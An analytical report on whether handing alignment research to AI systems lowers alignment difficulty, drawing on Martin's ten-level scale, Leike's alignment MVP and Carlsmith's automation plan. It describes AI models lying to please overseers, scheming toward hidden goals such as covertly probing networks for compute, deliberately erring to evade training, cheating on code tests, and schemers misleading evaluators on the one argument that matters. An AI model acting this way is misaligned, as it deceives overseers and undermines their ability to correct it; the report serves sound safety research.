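# How automating alignment research with AI changes the value of conceptual theory at each level of alignment difficulty

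## The scale of alignment difficulty and the work that could be delegated

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to keep them doing so as they become more capable. Researchers disagree about how hard this is. Some expect today's training methods to be enough if developers apply them carefully. Others doubt that any method could control a system more intelligent than its builders. Several AI laboratories plan to hand much of the remaining alignment research to AI systems. How well that plan can work depends on what kind of research is still needed, which in turn depends on how hard alignment is.

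*Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by the AI company Anthropic, groups scenarios for the difficulty of AI safety into three kinds. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Later that year, Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, represented the same uncertainty on a scale with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P vs. NP, and impossible. P vs. NP is an unsolved mathematical question, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

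The marks reflect more than the amount of labour a problem takes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives rough labour estimates for them, which its author got from a language model and which should be treated with caution. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. The Apollo programme, with the rocketry that led up to it, took more than three million. Mathematicians have so far put perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 into P vs. NP. According to the post, positions beyond Apollo reflect how much a problem needs a new way of thinking, which extra money and staff cannot reliably produce. AI systems could plausibly supply labour on the scale of Apollo, but it is much less clear whether they could supply the new way of thinking.

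### Martin's ten levels

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Martin (2023) replaced Olah's comparisons with techniques. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) if alignment is that hard.

A technique can be "enough" if it aligns systems strong enough to reduce the overall danger from AI, for example by doing alignment research themselves. It does not have to work on systems of unlimited intelligence.

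| Level | Technique that would suffice | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | None that needs a special technique; misuse and reckless objectives remain |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Crude instructions and hand-written rewards go wrong in edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too sparse to cover the edge cases |
| | *Good behaviour stops being enough evidence* | |
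| 4 | Scalable oversight | People cannot judge the work unaided, and the system learns to please them |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | The same failure, where overseers need AI help to improve their methods |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems | Systems alter their own internals to evade inspection |
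| | *Experiments stop being safe or informative* | |
| 8 | Theoretical research on misalignment | A sudden leap in capability makes earlier techniques useless |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Deep learning systems cannot be aligned, whatever the changes |
| 10 | None | Alignment is impossible in principle |

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Constitutional AI adds ratings from an AI model that imitates human raters. Both methods train a system based on its visible behavior.

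That stops being sufficient after level 3. Here Martin follows an argument by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. A system that understands its own situation and earns perfect marks from its human raters has probably learned to predict what they will approve, rather than adopted the goal they had in mind. Both would produce the same behaviour wherever the raters can check, so the raters cannot tell them apart by collecting a longer record of good behaviour.

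A 2024 sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, illustrates levels 4 and 5 with an imaginary assistant that forecasts better than any human expert. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise or lower the budget deficit. The true answer goes slightly against the overseer's bias, so the assistant gives a false answer that fits the bias. Training does not penalize this because nobody can check the answer for years. The remedy at these levels is scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems attack each other's answers before a human judge. At level 5, unlike level 4, AI systems also help to improve the oversight, so the scale already includes some delegation.

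At level 6 the failure is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. The sequel's example is a system that draws up excellent factory schedules while secretly studying the factory's network for weaknesses. Its aim is to get more computing power, and it will wait until it is certain of success. It would answer the deficit question truthfully, because people would eventually discover a lie and trust it less. Behavioural tests might never catch such a system, so overseers would have to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to look for signs of a hidden plan. Martin suspects a big jump in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 but gives no detailed argument for it. The need for a different kind of evidence would explain such a jump.

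Researchers disagree about how long interpretability would keep working. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that monitoring a model's thinking need not get harder as the model improves. A more capable model can pretend to be aligned more convincingly, but it is not clear that it can get better at not thinking about the pretence. At level 7, this hope fails. The sequel imagines a chess system with a hidden goal of keeping pawns on the board. Whenever training starts to favour pawn sacrifices, the system makes deliberate mistakes elsewhere, and training corrects those instead. Researchers can still contain such a system and study it. They would deliberately provoke the misbehaviour and leave it uncorrected to learn why it arises.

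This option is also unavailable above level 7. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the hypothesis of a sharp left turn, in which capabilities suddenly generalise and earlier alignment techniques become useless. If this happens, dangerous behaviour appears too quickly for anyone to respond, or only once the system is in use, and the system is too capable to contain. Weaker systems also stop being useful models for stronger ones, so a laboratory could solve scheming in every system it has and learn little about the next. Martin suspects that the other big jump is between levels 7 and 8.

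Fast AI progress alone does not put the world at level 8. A footnote in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* distinguishes the sharp left turn from progress that is very fast but continuous, for instance because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The two might look almost identical to outsiders, but a chain of AI systems, each overseeing a slightly stronger successor, could still work if progress is continuous.

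### How much weight the scale can bear

The scale ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them. Martin ranked them by his own judgement of which techniques solve every problem the earlier ones solve, and more. He found little agreement among researchers about which technique fixes which failure.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a different order in the comments under the post. He argued that human feedback selects for deception, even in systems with no strategic awareness, because it directly rewards whatever looks good to the rater, and he cited a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. He considered simple prompting safer and thought it would still work in some worlds too hard for human feedback. He also moved contained experiments from level 7 down to fourth place, because if a sandbox test reliably reveals misbehaviour, developers can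 test the system and hardly need oversight tools. Martin replied that careful feedback does beat prompting in the easy worlds. By experiments he meant studying misaligned systems to find general rules that would hold for stronger ones, which is much more demanding than a pass-or-fail test before release. This reply justifies the position of level 7 but makes that level depend partly on theory.

Joseph Bloom, another commenter, objected to describing the world by the solutions that would work in it. He pointed out that medicine does not advance by ranking diseases by how hard they are to cure. Martin largely conceded the point and called the scale an unscientific aid to orientation, mainly for people in governance and strategy. This report can use it for little more than that, because the levels describe conditions under which a given kind of evidence can be trusted, and nobody has measured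 which of those conditions holds.

Experience with existing models is only limited evidence of how difficult alignment will be. Martin placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3 in 2023. Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reading their transcripts, and that the misaligned models found so far had been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their misaligned reasoning. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in the news outlet Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. We would expect success with such models at level 2, but also at level 6 or 8 before the harder problems appear.

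### Conceptual theory and empirical research

In empirical alignment research, researchers test claims by running experiments on AI models. Conceptual theory works out what alignment, goals, deception and generalisation are, and what would count as evidence about them. Researchers test its claims mainly through argument and mathematics, so a counterexample or a gap in a proof counts against a theoretical claim as a failed experiment counts against an empirical one.

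Anthropic argued for putting experiments first because rapid progress usually needs constant contact with a source of "ground truth", and the space of possible systems and failures is too large to explore by theory alone. It added that theorists without data may focus on problems that never arise and miss others that do. The company still saw a place for theory, and noted that good experiments often make better theory possible. The argument is persuasive as long as experiments remain informative, which on Martin's scale means up to level 7.

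Level 8 is the only level where the scale names theory as the sufficient technique, because researchers would need to understand in advance how a model will generalise what it has learned. It corresponds roughly to the P vs. NP mark on Olah's line. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* lists decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents, among the candidates for the missing advance. It also argues that one such discovery probably won't determine whether alignment succeeds, since safety in most fields has come from many layers of precaution.

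At the intermediate levels, 4 to 7, theory has a less visible role, which is to supply the concepts that the other techniques use. To penalise deceptive thinking, an overseer needs an account of what makes a thought deceptive before using any interpretability tool to look for it. The designer of a debate has to explain why honest arguments should beat dishonest ones.

### The three parts of a research project

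An alignment research project has three parts, and any of them could be delegated. The first is specifying what the work must achieve and which metric or definition to judge it by. The second is doing the work, and the third is verifying that it achieved what was wanted and didn't just score well. Studies of whether language models are honest show how much these parts differ in difficulty.

According to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), many earlier benchmarks presented as tests of honesty measured accuracy, so a model could improve its score simply by knowing more. The paper defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's own belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. It defines belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

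Working from this definition, the researchers wrote 1,500 examples, each with a pressure prompt that gave the model a reason to lie. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and compared the answers across 30 models. Among the ten models in their summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A benchmark built to the old specification would have counted the gain in accuracy as a gain in honesty.

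The team labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automated pipeline, and the two sets of labels agreed in 86.4% of cases. This shows that the AI judge mostly interpreted the answers as a person would, but not whether the models believed the answers they gave to the neutral questions. Ren and colleagues built intent, the other half of the definition, into the scenarios and did not measure it separately.

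Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind wanted examples of strategic deception for *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be no more strategic than the insect. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes with what the listener believes, but they can't know which experiments to run until someone has drawn the distinctions.

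*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other teams had trained to lie for research purposes. It found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so earlier results on lie detectors, both good and bad, had rested on doubtful labels. The team then built 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Detectors that use a model's internal activity or its word probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the new models, where 0.50 is chance. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues call the underlying problem circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is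 already a form of lie detection.

The definition of a lie is still changing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts as a lie any answer that contradicts the model's "default belief", the view its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. If a role-play prompt leads a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, its answer is a lie by this definition, though the definition in *Did you lie?* would not count it as one. More data from the same experiment would not settle which label is right, because the choice depends on what people want a lie detector for.

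AI systems already do much of the middle part of this research. For the 13 new models, Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 training questions each and GPT-5.5 edited the resulting transcripts. People decided what a lie is and judged whether the models were really telling one. Most of the trouble in this line of research came from those two tasks.

Any plan to delegate alignment research, whether it hands over the middle part or the whole project, therefore has to answer three questions:

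- Does delegation make the intermediate levels easier, or does it only get the same work done faster?
- Does it make human conceptual theory more or less valuable for specifying and verifying the work? Cheap experiments could leave definitions and judgement as the scarce part, unless the delegate, the AI system that takes over the research, can be trusted with those too.
- At which levels is the plan credible? A delegate that runs excellent experiments could be a great help at level 4 and almost none at level 8.

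## The plan to align a research assistant first

In "A minimal viable product for alignment", a March 2022 post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a smaller goal than solving the whole alignment problem. He suggested building an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. He called this system an alignment MVP, after the business term "minimal viable product", which means the simplest version of a product that customers can use. People would have to align the MVP before it could help them with the rest.

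Leike relied on two premises. The first is that nobody needs to find an alignment method that works for systems of unlimited capability. Such a method may exist, but people may be unable to find it by themselves. If they can align the next generation of systems, those systems can help them align the generation after that. The second premise is that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Leike wrote that he found it much easier to recognize a promising alignment idea than to think of one. People might therefore gain a lot by picking the best of a hundred or a million ideas from a model. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, he cited the same premise as a reason to be optimistic about automating alignment research. Other researchers dispute that it holds for alignment.

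The first system would not have to meet a very high standard. It could be useful without being smarter than the best human experts, because it would work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet. It would not have to share everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes gave people helpful information. Leike thought people might be able to align such a system using only reinforcement learning from human feedback and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. Both techniques belong to the lower half of Martin's scale.

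Leike also responded to doubts that people can judge an AI system's alignment proposals. He argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from other people. This is true, but it only shows that poor judgement would harm every plan. A proposal from an AI system could still be harder to judge than the same proposal from a colleague.

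In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to pursue this idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, describes the team's goal as building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem for superintelligent systems. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both leaders had left.

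The plan remains popular. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls it "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence but expresses doubt that people could judge the results well enough. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating alignment research matters more as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace, but acknowledged that measuring the success of alignment research is extremely hard. The company has begun testing AI agents on narrow alignment tasks. Its technical paper about those tests credits the idea of automating alignment research to Leike and Sutskever, and says only that laboratories "may eventually" let agents do it.

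In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that the problem increasingly looked solvable. He had been unsure whether developers could keep models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and some early results were worrying. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. According to a reply in the comments on his blog, there will be a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research while people still check the important results. The reply lists fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, among the weakest points of the plan and reports little progress in getting models to do them better.

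### Why experiments come first

Leike's original post said little about the order in which AI systems should take over different kinds of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed an order in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and his version is the most fully worked out.

Carlsmith's definition of an alignment MVP is more demanding than Leike's. The system must safely perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, including tasks Leike's assistant could have left to people, such as choosing a research strategy or finding the flaw in a philosophical argument. Carlsmith still expects such a system to be easier to align than a superintelligence. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence directly could also build the MVP, and the MVP might help people build an aligned superintelligence when they couldn't do so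 directly.

An MVP in this sense doesn't have to make human researchers obsolete. Carlsmith uses a separate term, "hand-off", for the point at which people no longer contribute to the quality or safety of the research. Before that point, they could review the work as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem, without necessarily delaying it. A large part of his case is that if AI systems rapidly accelerate the development of more capable AI while safety still depends on a few human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time.

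Which kinds of research are automated first depends on how people can check them. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, progress means improving a clear metric, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. "Normal science" rarely has a single metric, but researchers can compare an idea with experimental results or check its mathematics. In "conceptual research" they have to form a view by thinking and arguing about the question, because they can't do either of those checks, at least not by the time they need an answer. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future work largely like this.

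This classification doesn't depend on the kind of thinking behind the research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He also counts mathematics. His classification therefore splits conceptual theory as described earlier. A proof that honest arguments win a certain kind of debate counts as normal science because people can check it well, but the claim that the proof uses the right definition of honesty does not.

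Carlsmith expects normal science to be the easier of the two to automate safely because people have a good record of evaluating it. Physicists and biologists have made steady progress and agree about much of it. Developers can use reliable evaluations to train an AI system, and can see when its work is going wrong and adjust. Empirical alignment research has further advantages. Researchers have full access to a model's behaviour and internals, and can repeat experiments at computer speed. Many of the experiments need less computing power than research on capabilities. One of his examples of empirical alignment research is the discovery that language models trained to write insecure code start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Several explanations were possible, but each implied further predictions that researchers could test.

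The record for conceptual research is much weaker. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good but still disagree about the answers, and alignment researchers do no better. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about alignment, who remarked that people had spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe him or the more optimistic Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky added that both men were at least honest, while an AI system making the same arguments might not be.

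Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building the MVP will not require a major conceptual advance, and will mainly require much more of the experimental work that researchers already do. He compares this to building an AI system that can do physics, which would not require engineers to make much progress in physics themselves. The plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, use it to improve the methods for evaluating AI work, and then use those methods to automate conceptual research.

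### Judging an output and judging the process behind it

The middle step depends on the difference between output-focused evaluation, in which people examine the work itself, and process-focused evaluation, in which they examine whoever or whatever produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can find out who wrote the book and how the publisher reviewed it.

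Most judgements combine the two, often without anyone noticing. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is examining the story, but is also assuming that an ordinary person could not invent one so good. The same story would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. Similarly, a manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones, so the manager's review is good enough only with some assurance that the employee is not trying to hide any.

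Leike's argument about human proposals left this difficulty open. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get things right. They have less reason to think so of an AI system, because its training may have taught it to please its evaluators or cheat on their tests. The same paper therefore needs closer checking if an AI system wrote it.

AI systems can help with the checking, for instance through debate or by dividing a large question into smaller ones. This kind of scalable oversight mostly strengthens output-focused evaluation, and nobody knows how far it can go. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. He thinks the prospects are better for an MVP, because its work would be at the level of top human experts and the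 judges could be experts themselves.

When people cannot judge an AI system's output well, they have to rely more on evidence about how the system produced it. They need to know whether honest and careful work on tasks they can check generalises to tasks they cannot. Researchers can study the system's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or use interpretability and other forms of transparency to find out what it is trying to do. With a perfect transparency tool, they could establish that a system was doing its best to answer a question even if they could not follow the answer.

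### From experiments to trust in an argument

Suppose an AI system argues that a new training method will not produce scheming in models far more capable than any that exist. No laboratory can test this claim yet, and human experts disagree about the argument. A laboratory can still combine the methods Carlsmith proposes and run experiments to find out how much to trust the system's judgement of such arguments.

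To do this, it needs arguments whose quality it already knows. It can insert subtle mistakes into sound philosophical arguments and record them. It can add narrow questions on which philosophers agree, and forecasts of events that happened after the system's training data ends. Some of these problems will be easy enough for the human evaluators to judge directly, but in others the evaluators will miss the mistake, and only the people who inserted it will know the answer.

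The laboratory then trains a copy of the system to assess the easy arguments and tests it on the hard ones. If the copy does well, its good judgement has carried over from problems the evaluators could judge to problems they could not. If it instead approves the hard arguments the evaluators liked, including flawed ones, it has probably learned to predict human approval.

One such result would be weak evidence, because it might depend on the topic, the wording or some detail of the training. Automated empirical research would help most here. AI agents could repeat the experiment with hundreds of training methods and kinds of argument, look for the conditions under which good judgement carries over, and test their explanation on new cases. Other agents could examine the system's internals for signs that it was tracking what readers would like. People could check this work as they check other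 experiments.

The laboratory would then return to the original argument. If systems trained in the same way had stayed reliable as the problems got harder, it would have a reason to take the argument seriously. The argument would still be unverified, because the laboratory would be extrapolating from cases where it knew the answer to one where it did not, and its conclusion would be only as reliable as that extrapolation.

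A commenter under Carlsmith's essay pointed out that this could fail even with systems that are not scheming. A training method may produce work that is good or work that only looks good to people, and the two may be indistinguishable on every problem that people can check. The inserted mistakes partly address this, since some of them look fine to the evaluators. But researchers can insert only the kinds of mistake they already understand. If the AI system's argument goes wrong because of a mistaken concept of scheming that the researchers share, none of their test arguments will contain that mistake.

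Scheming would be a more direct problem, because a scheming system could assess every test argument honestly and mislead people only about the one that mattered. Carlsmith suggests that the first systems able to do alignment research at expert level may not be schemers, particularly if they are built much like current models. If they do scheme, laboratories might be able to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, laboratories could get research from schemers under strict controls, checking every output and blocking any dangerous action. Carlsmith finds this option frightening, and he expects it to work better for experiments than for conceptual arguments, because people can check experiments without trusting the system that ran them.

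The example is therefore most convincing at levels 4 and 5, where the delegate may try to please its overseers but has no hidden plan. At level 6, the behavioural tests would be of little use without interpretability. At level 8, where results from weaker systems stop applying to stronger ones, the extrapolation would fail, possibly without warning.

### Whether capabilities research will be automated sooner

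If AI systems can automate capabilities research well before alignment research, the plan may come too late. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay said nobody can rule this out, because capabilities research has much firmer feedback. Developers can measure progress by benchmarks, revenue from AI products and eventually the world's output of chips and electricity. Alignment researchers ultimately depend on human judgement, which may be wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, while a failure of alignment could be permanent. If capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, work on automating alignment won't remove that difference. The commenter concluded that society would need norms or laws to slow capabilities research.

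Carlsmith largely agreed. He regards restraint in developing capabilities as extremely important even if the automation of alignment research succeeds, since doing that research during an explosion in AI capabilities would be very dangerous. But he also argues that companies have a commercial reason to stop models from cheating on tests or flattering their users, because these problems hinder capabilities research too. Companies also have a commercial reason to automate biology and physics, where good work is also hard to recognise. If they learn to evaluate AI research in those fields, much of what they learn should apply to empirical alignment research.

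He thinks this reassurance has limits. A company that trusts a flawed result in capabilities research may lose a training run and try again, but a flawed argument that a system is safe could lead to a catastrophe. Companies might also automate AI research first, and biology only once their systems were much more powerful and more likely to scheme.

The commercial incentive may be weaker than he hopes for another reason. One critic imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising it a reward if it turned the money into $1 billion. The owner would withdraw the money, spend a year checking for fraud and other trouble, and only then give the reward, without having to understand the business plan. Many valuable tasks can be judged this way, because bad work eventually becomes apparent and the customer can wait. Carlsmith notes that such slow and scarce rewards are hard to train on. The critic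 replied that people reached the Moon without having trained on Moon landings, so a system able to pursue long-term goals might not need such training either. If the critic is right, companies could automate much of the economy without learning to evaluate work whose failure would come too late to correct.

Leike had raised a related concern in 2022. Much of the daily work in empirical alignment research is similar to other machine-learning research, so a system like the MVP could speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. He replied that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway as models improved, and that work on an MVP would then make little difference to the overall pace. This is a defense against the objection that the plan would make things worse, but it is no reason to expect alignment research to be ready in time.

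### Why some human work has to come early

An alignment researcher who commented on a forum post linking to Leike's proposal considered AI help with alignment a major reason for optimism, and also a major reason why their own work might not matter in the long run. But they gave several reasons to do alignment research before that help is available.

Human alignment research could still be useful under this plan, partly because overseers have to know what progress looks like. People who are good at alignment research are more likely to recognise good work from an AI system and to train it to do more of the same, so doing the research is also a way to learn how to automate it. Some of the work may also have to happen in sequence. If so, even a laboratory with a million AI researchers could not compress all of it into the last few months, and it would benefit from anything people had finished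 earlier. AI systems might be worse at some parts of alignment research than at others, or become dangerous before they become good at it, so human work could remain useful even if AI systems did most of the total. Finally, alignment might turn out to be impossible, and the earlier people found that out, the more time they would have to avoid building dangerous systems.

The commenter still thought that researchers should spend a significant share of their time getting good alignment research out of early AI systems, and that this was about as important as doing the research directly. Their point would amend the plan without rejecting it. Leike did not assume that people would have any fundamentally new ideas about alignment. But if people must understand the subject well enough to train and judge their assistants, they may have to develop some of those ideas themselves before the assistants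 arrive.

### Human theory before and after the first step

If Carlsmith's sequence works, most human theory can wait. People would need enough theory to direct the experiments and assemble the evidence that the MVP is safe. Carlsmith agrees that assembling this evidence is partly conceptual work. AI systems could do most of the remaining theory once people had good reason to trust them with it. Human theorists might still be useful then, but they would no longer be scarce.

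The plan then depends on whether people can judge the first step, automated empirical research, with the theory they already have. One reason to doubt that they can is that nobody can safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the system they care about, and they can get this wrong even if the experiment has no flaws.

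Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that this problem occurs throughout normal science. They had looked up how long small signalling molecules in the brain take to be reabsorbed, and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. The commenter thought one of the experiments had actually measured how long the molecules take to leave the gap between two nerve cells. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both numbers, so more data could not have revealed the mistake to someone who never asked what the experiment was measuring.

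Carlsmith replied that he had never denied that science needs conceptual thinking. He argued that what matters for automation is whether people can test an idea once an AI system has suggested it, and that here they plausibly could, by designing an experiment that separates the two processes. This reply works well for the brain example, and it also answers part of the problem with lie detectors, since researchers could test whether models trained to lie really held the beliefs in question.

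No experiment can settle whether sincere role-play counts as lying, and the reply does not address this dispute. An automated researcher that optimised a detector for one definition could produce excellent results that were useless under the other definition. Carlsmith observes that rockets and nuclear reactors needed little research that experiment or mathematics could not check, but rocket engineers already agreed on what a successful flight was. Alignment researchers have no such agreement about honesty or scheming, and an AI agent needs a working definition of both before it can begin experimenting.

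## Whether delegation lowers the difficulty level or only the cost

An AI system that does alignment research could let people succeed with easier techniques than they would otherwise need, which would in effect move alignment to a lower level on Martin's scale. Or it could leave the level unchanged and reduce the work of reaching it. It might also save them little work, because they would still have to establish that the results are safe. The question came up in the comments under *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the 2024 sequel to Martin's original post.

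### High impact tasks and the cost curve

In the sequel, aligning an AI system means getting it to do certain "high impact tasks", which substantially reduce the overall danger from AI, as people intend. Examples include protecting computer systems against any attacker, predicting the long-term consequences of political decisions, and countering biological weapons with vaccines that spread from person to person. The most extreme examples are building self-replicating nanotechnology and running much of the economy and the military. Different systems can do these tasks, and each task can reduce the danger a little, unlike the single "pivotal act" by a single system that earlier writers often imagined.

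Some high-impact tasks are themselves alignment research. An AI system might discover new loss functions (the formulas that training minimises), judge whether other systems are aligned, or search a model's internals for hidden goals. The sequel restates the alignment problem as whether people and weaker AI systems can, by doing a limited set of these research tasks, produce systems able to eliminate the risk from dangerous AI.

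The sequel also sketches a curve of the effort research takes at each difficulty level. The same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, partly because the techniques are more complicated. Researchers also can't yet observe the failures they are trying to prevent, so they have to work with toy models that may be unrepresentative.

Checking the results also takes more effort as difficulty rises. A high score on a truthfulness benchmark may be enough at the lower levels, but at the higher levels even long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability could give false reassurance. The sequel describes the increase as exponential but offers no measurements, so this is best read as a judgement about the general shape of the curve.

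A commenter suggested that automation could slow the rise in effort as alignment gets harder. Constitutional AI is more complicated than reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it may not be much harder for a company to use, because an AI model produces the extra feedback. In the commenter's worst case, effort would rise exponentially without automation and linearly with it. In the best case, AI systems do all the additional work, so harder techniques take people no more effort than easier ones.

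Martin agreed that AI help could change the curve a great deal. He had left it out because the curve shows the cost of achieving the high impact tasks, and automating alignment research is one of those tasks, so he couldn't estimate its cost by assuming it had already been done. He acknowledged that this was unrealistic, because AI systems will take over parts of alignment research long before they can do all of it.

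Martin then made the stronger claim that if AI systems automate alignment, what counts is how hard it is to align the system that does the automating. Suppose that scalable oversight, the technique at level 4, is enough to align a system that can fully automate interpretability, the technique at level 6. People use the resulting tools to align a more powerful system, which then designs defences against cyberattacks and exposes misaligned AI elsewhere. Martin wrote that the actual difficulty in this case was 4.

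### Two systems with two levels

In Martin's example, somebody still has to build tools that can detect a hidden plan, and the more powerful system would still scheme if nobody used them. Delegation changes only the hardest technique that people have to develop themselves. A laboratory deciding what its staff should work on this year would want to know that this technique is at level 4, while a government deciding whether to let the laboratory train the more powerful system would want to know that the system itself is at level 6.

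Using one number for both leads to double counting. Level 5 already includes research assistance from AI systems aligned by the techniques of levels 1 to 4. Someone might place the world at level 5 because people will need this assistance, then lower the estimate to 4 because the assistance is available. Under Martin's rule, no world could be at level 5, because the assistants that define it are aligned by easier techniques. Levels 6 and 7 have a milder version of the problem, since they also rely on the AI-assisted overseers from the levels below.

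The simplest remedy is to give each system its own level. In Martin's example, the delegate is at level 4, and its successor, the more powerful system that people want the delegate to help align, is at level 6.

This is close to a proposal by Stephen McAleese to represent alignment difficulty as a line on a graph, with the difficulty of a task on one axis and the complexity of the feedback needed to align a system that can do it on the other. Alignment is easy if the line is nearly flat, because more capable systems need only slightly better feedback, and hard if the line is steep.

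Martin at first thought this was an improvement on his scale, but the sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, rejects it and argues that the two dimensions mostly go together. People who expect alignment to need very complex feedback also tend to think that only very powerful AI could make the world safe, because they expect other developers to release dangerous systems. Optimists tend to think that simpler feedback and more modest tasks would be enough.

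This is evidence about how opinions cluster, and the facts might not cluster the same way. A commenter objected that the difficulty of the protective tasks depends more on whether attack or defence has the advantage in areas like biotechnology. Martin conceded that this was perhaps the most important factor, and added others, including how quickly dangerous technology spreads and whether hostile countries have it. If those factors matter that much, the two dimensions could easily vary independently. His own example also depends on both dimensions, because it compares two systems in the same world that differ in what they can do and in how hard they are to align.

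### When a delegate is worth having

Martin's example suggests a condition for any plan of this kind: people must be able to align the delegate with easier techniques than its successor needs. It can be written in symbols. Let A(c) be the difficulty level of a system with capability c. Let r be the capability needed for the research and s the capability of the successor, and let h be the highest level whose techniques people have already mastered. Delegation lowers the level that people have to reach by themselves only if

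A(r) ≤ h < A(s).

If A(s) were no higher than h, people could align the successor directly, and a delegate would only save them work. If A(r) were higher than h, they could not align the delegate. The condition A(r) ≤ h < A(s) is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because people also have to know that it holds. From level 4 upwards, good behaviour is no longer enough evidence of that.

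Using AI to discover better alignment techniques would help little at levels 1 to 3, because developers already use the techniques that would suffice there. An AI system could still write feedback or look for edge cases. This might determine whether a known technique is used carefully or carelessly, but it wouldn't change the difficulty level.

At levels 4 and 5, there is a real gap between the delegate and its successor. The weaker delegate could help build the oversight the successor needs, for instance by running thousands of debates on questions with known answers to find out when dishonest arguments win. People could check much of this work with methods they already have.

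Delegation could also help a lot at level 6, where interpretability takes a great deal of labour, but the condition is harder to meet. The delegate must be capable enough to build tools that detect scheming, and must not be scheming itself. Carlsmith hopes that the first such systems will not be schemers, but they might be, because a long research project requires planning and an understanding of how AI training works, both of which would also help a system to scheme. If systems start to scheme at the same time as they become able to do the research, people would be asking a schemer to build the tool that could expose it.

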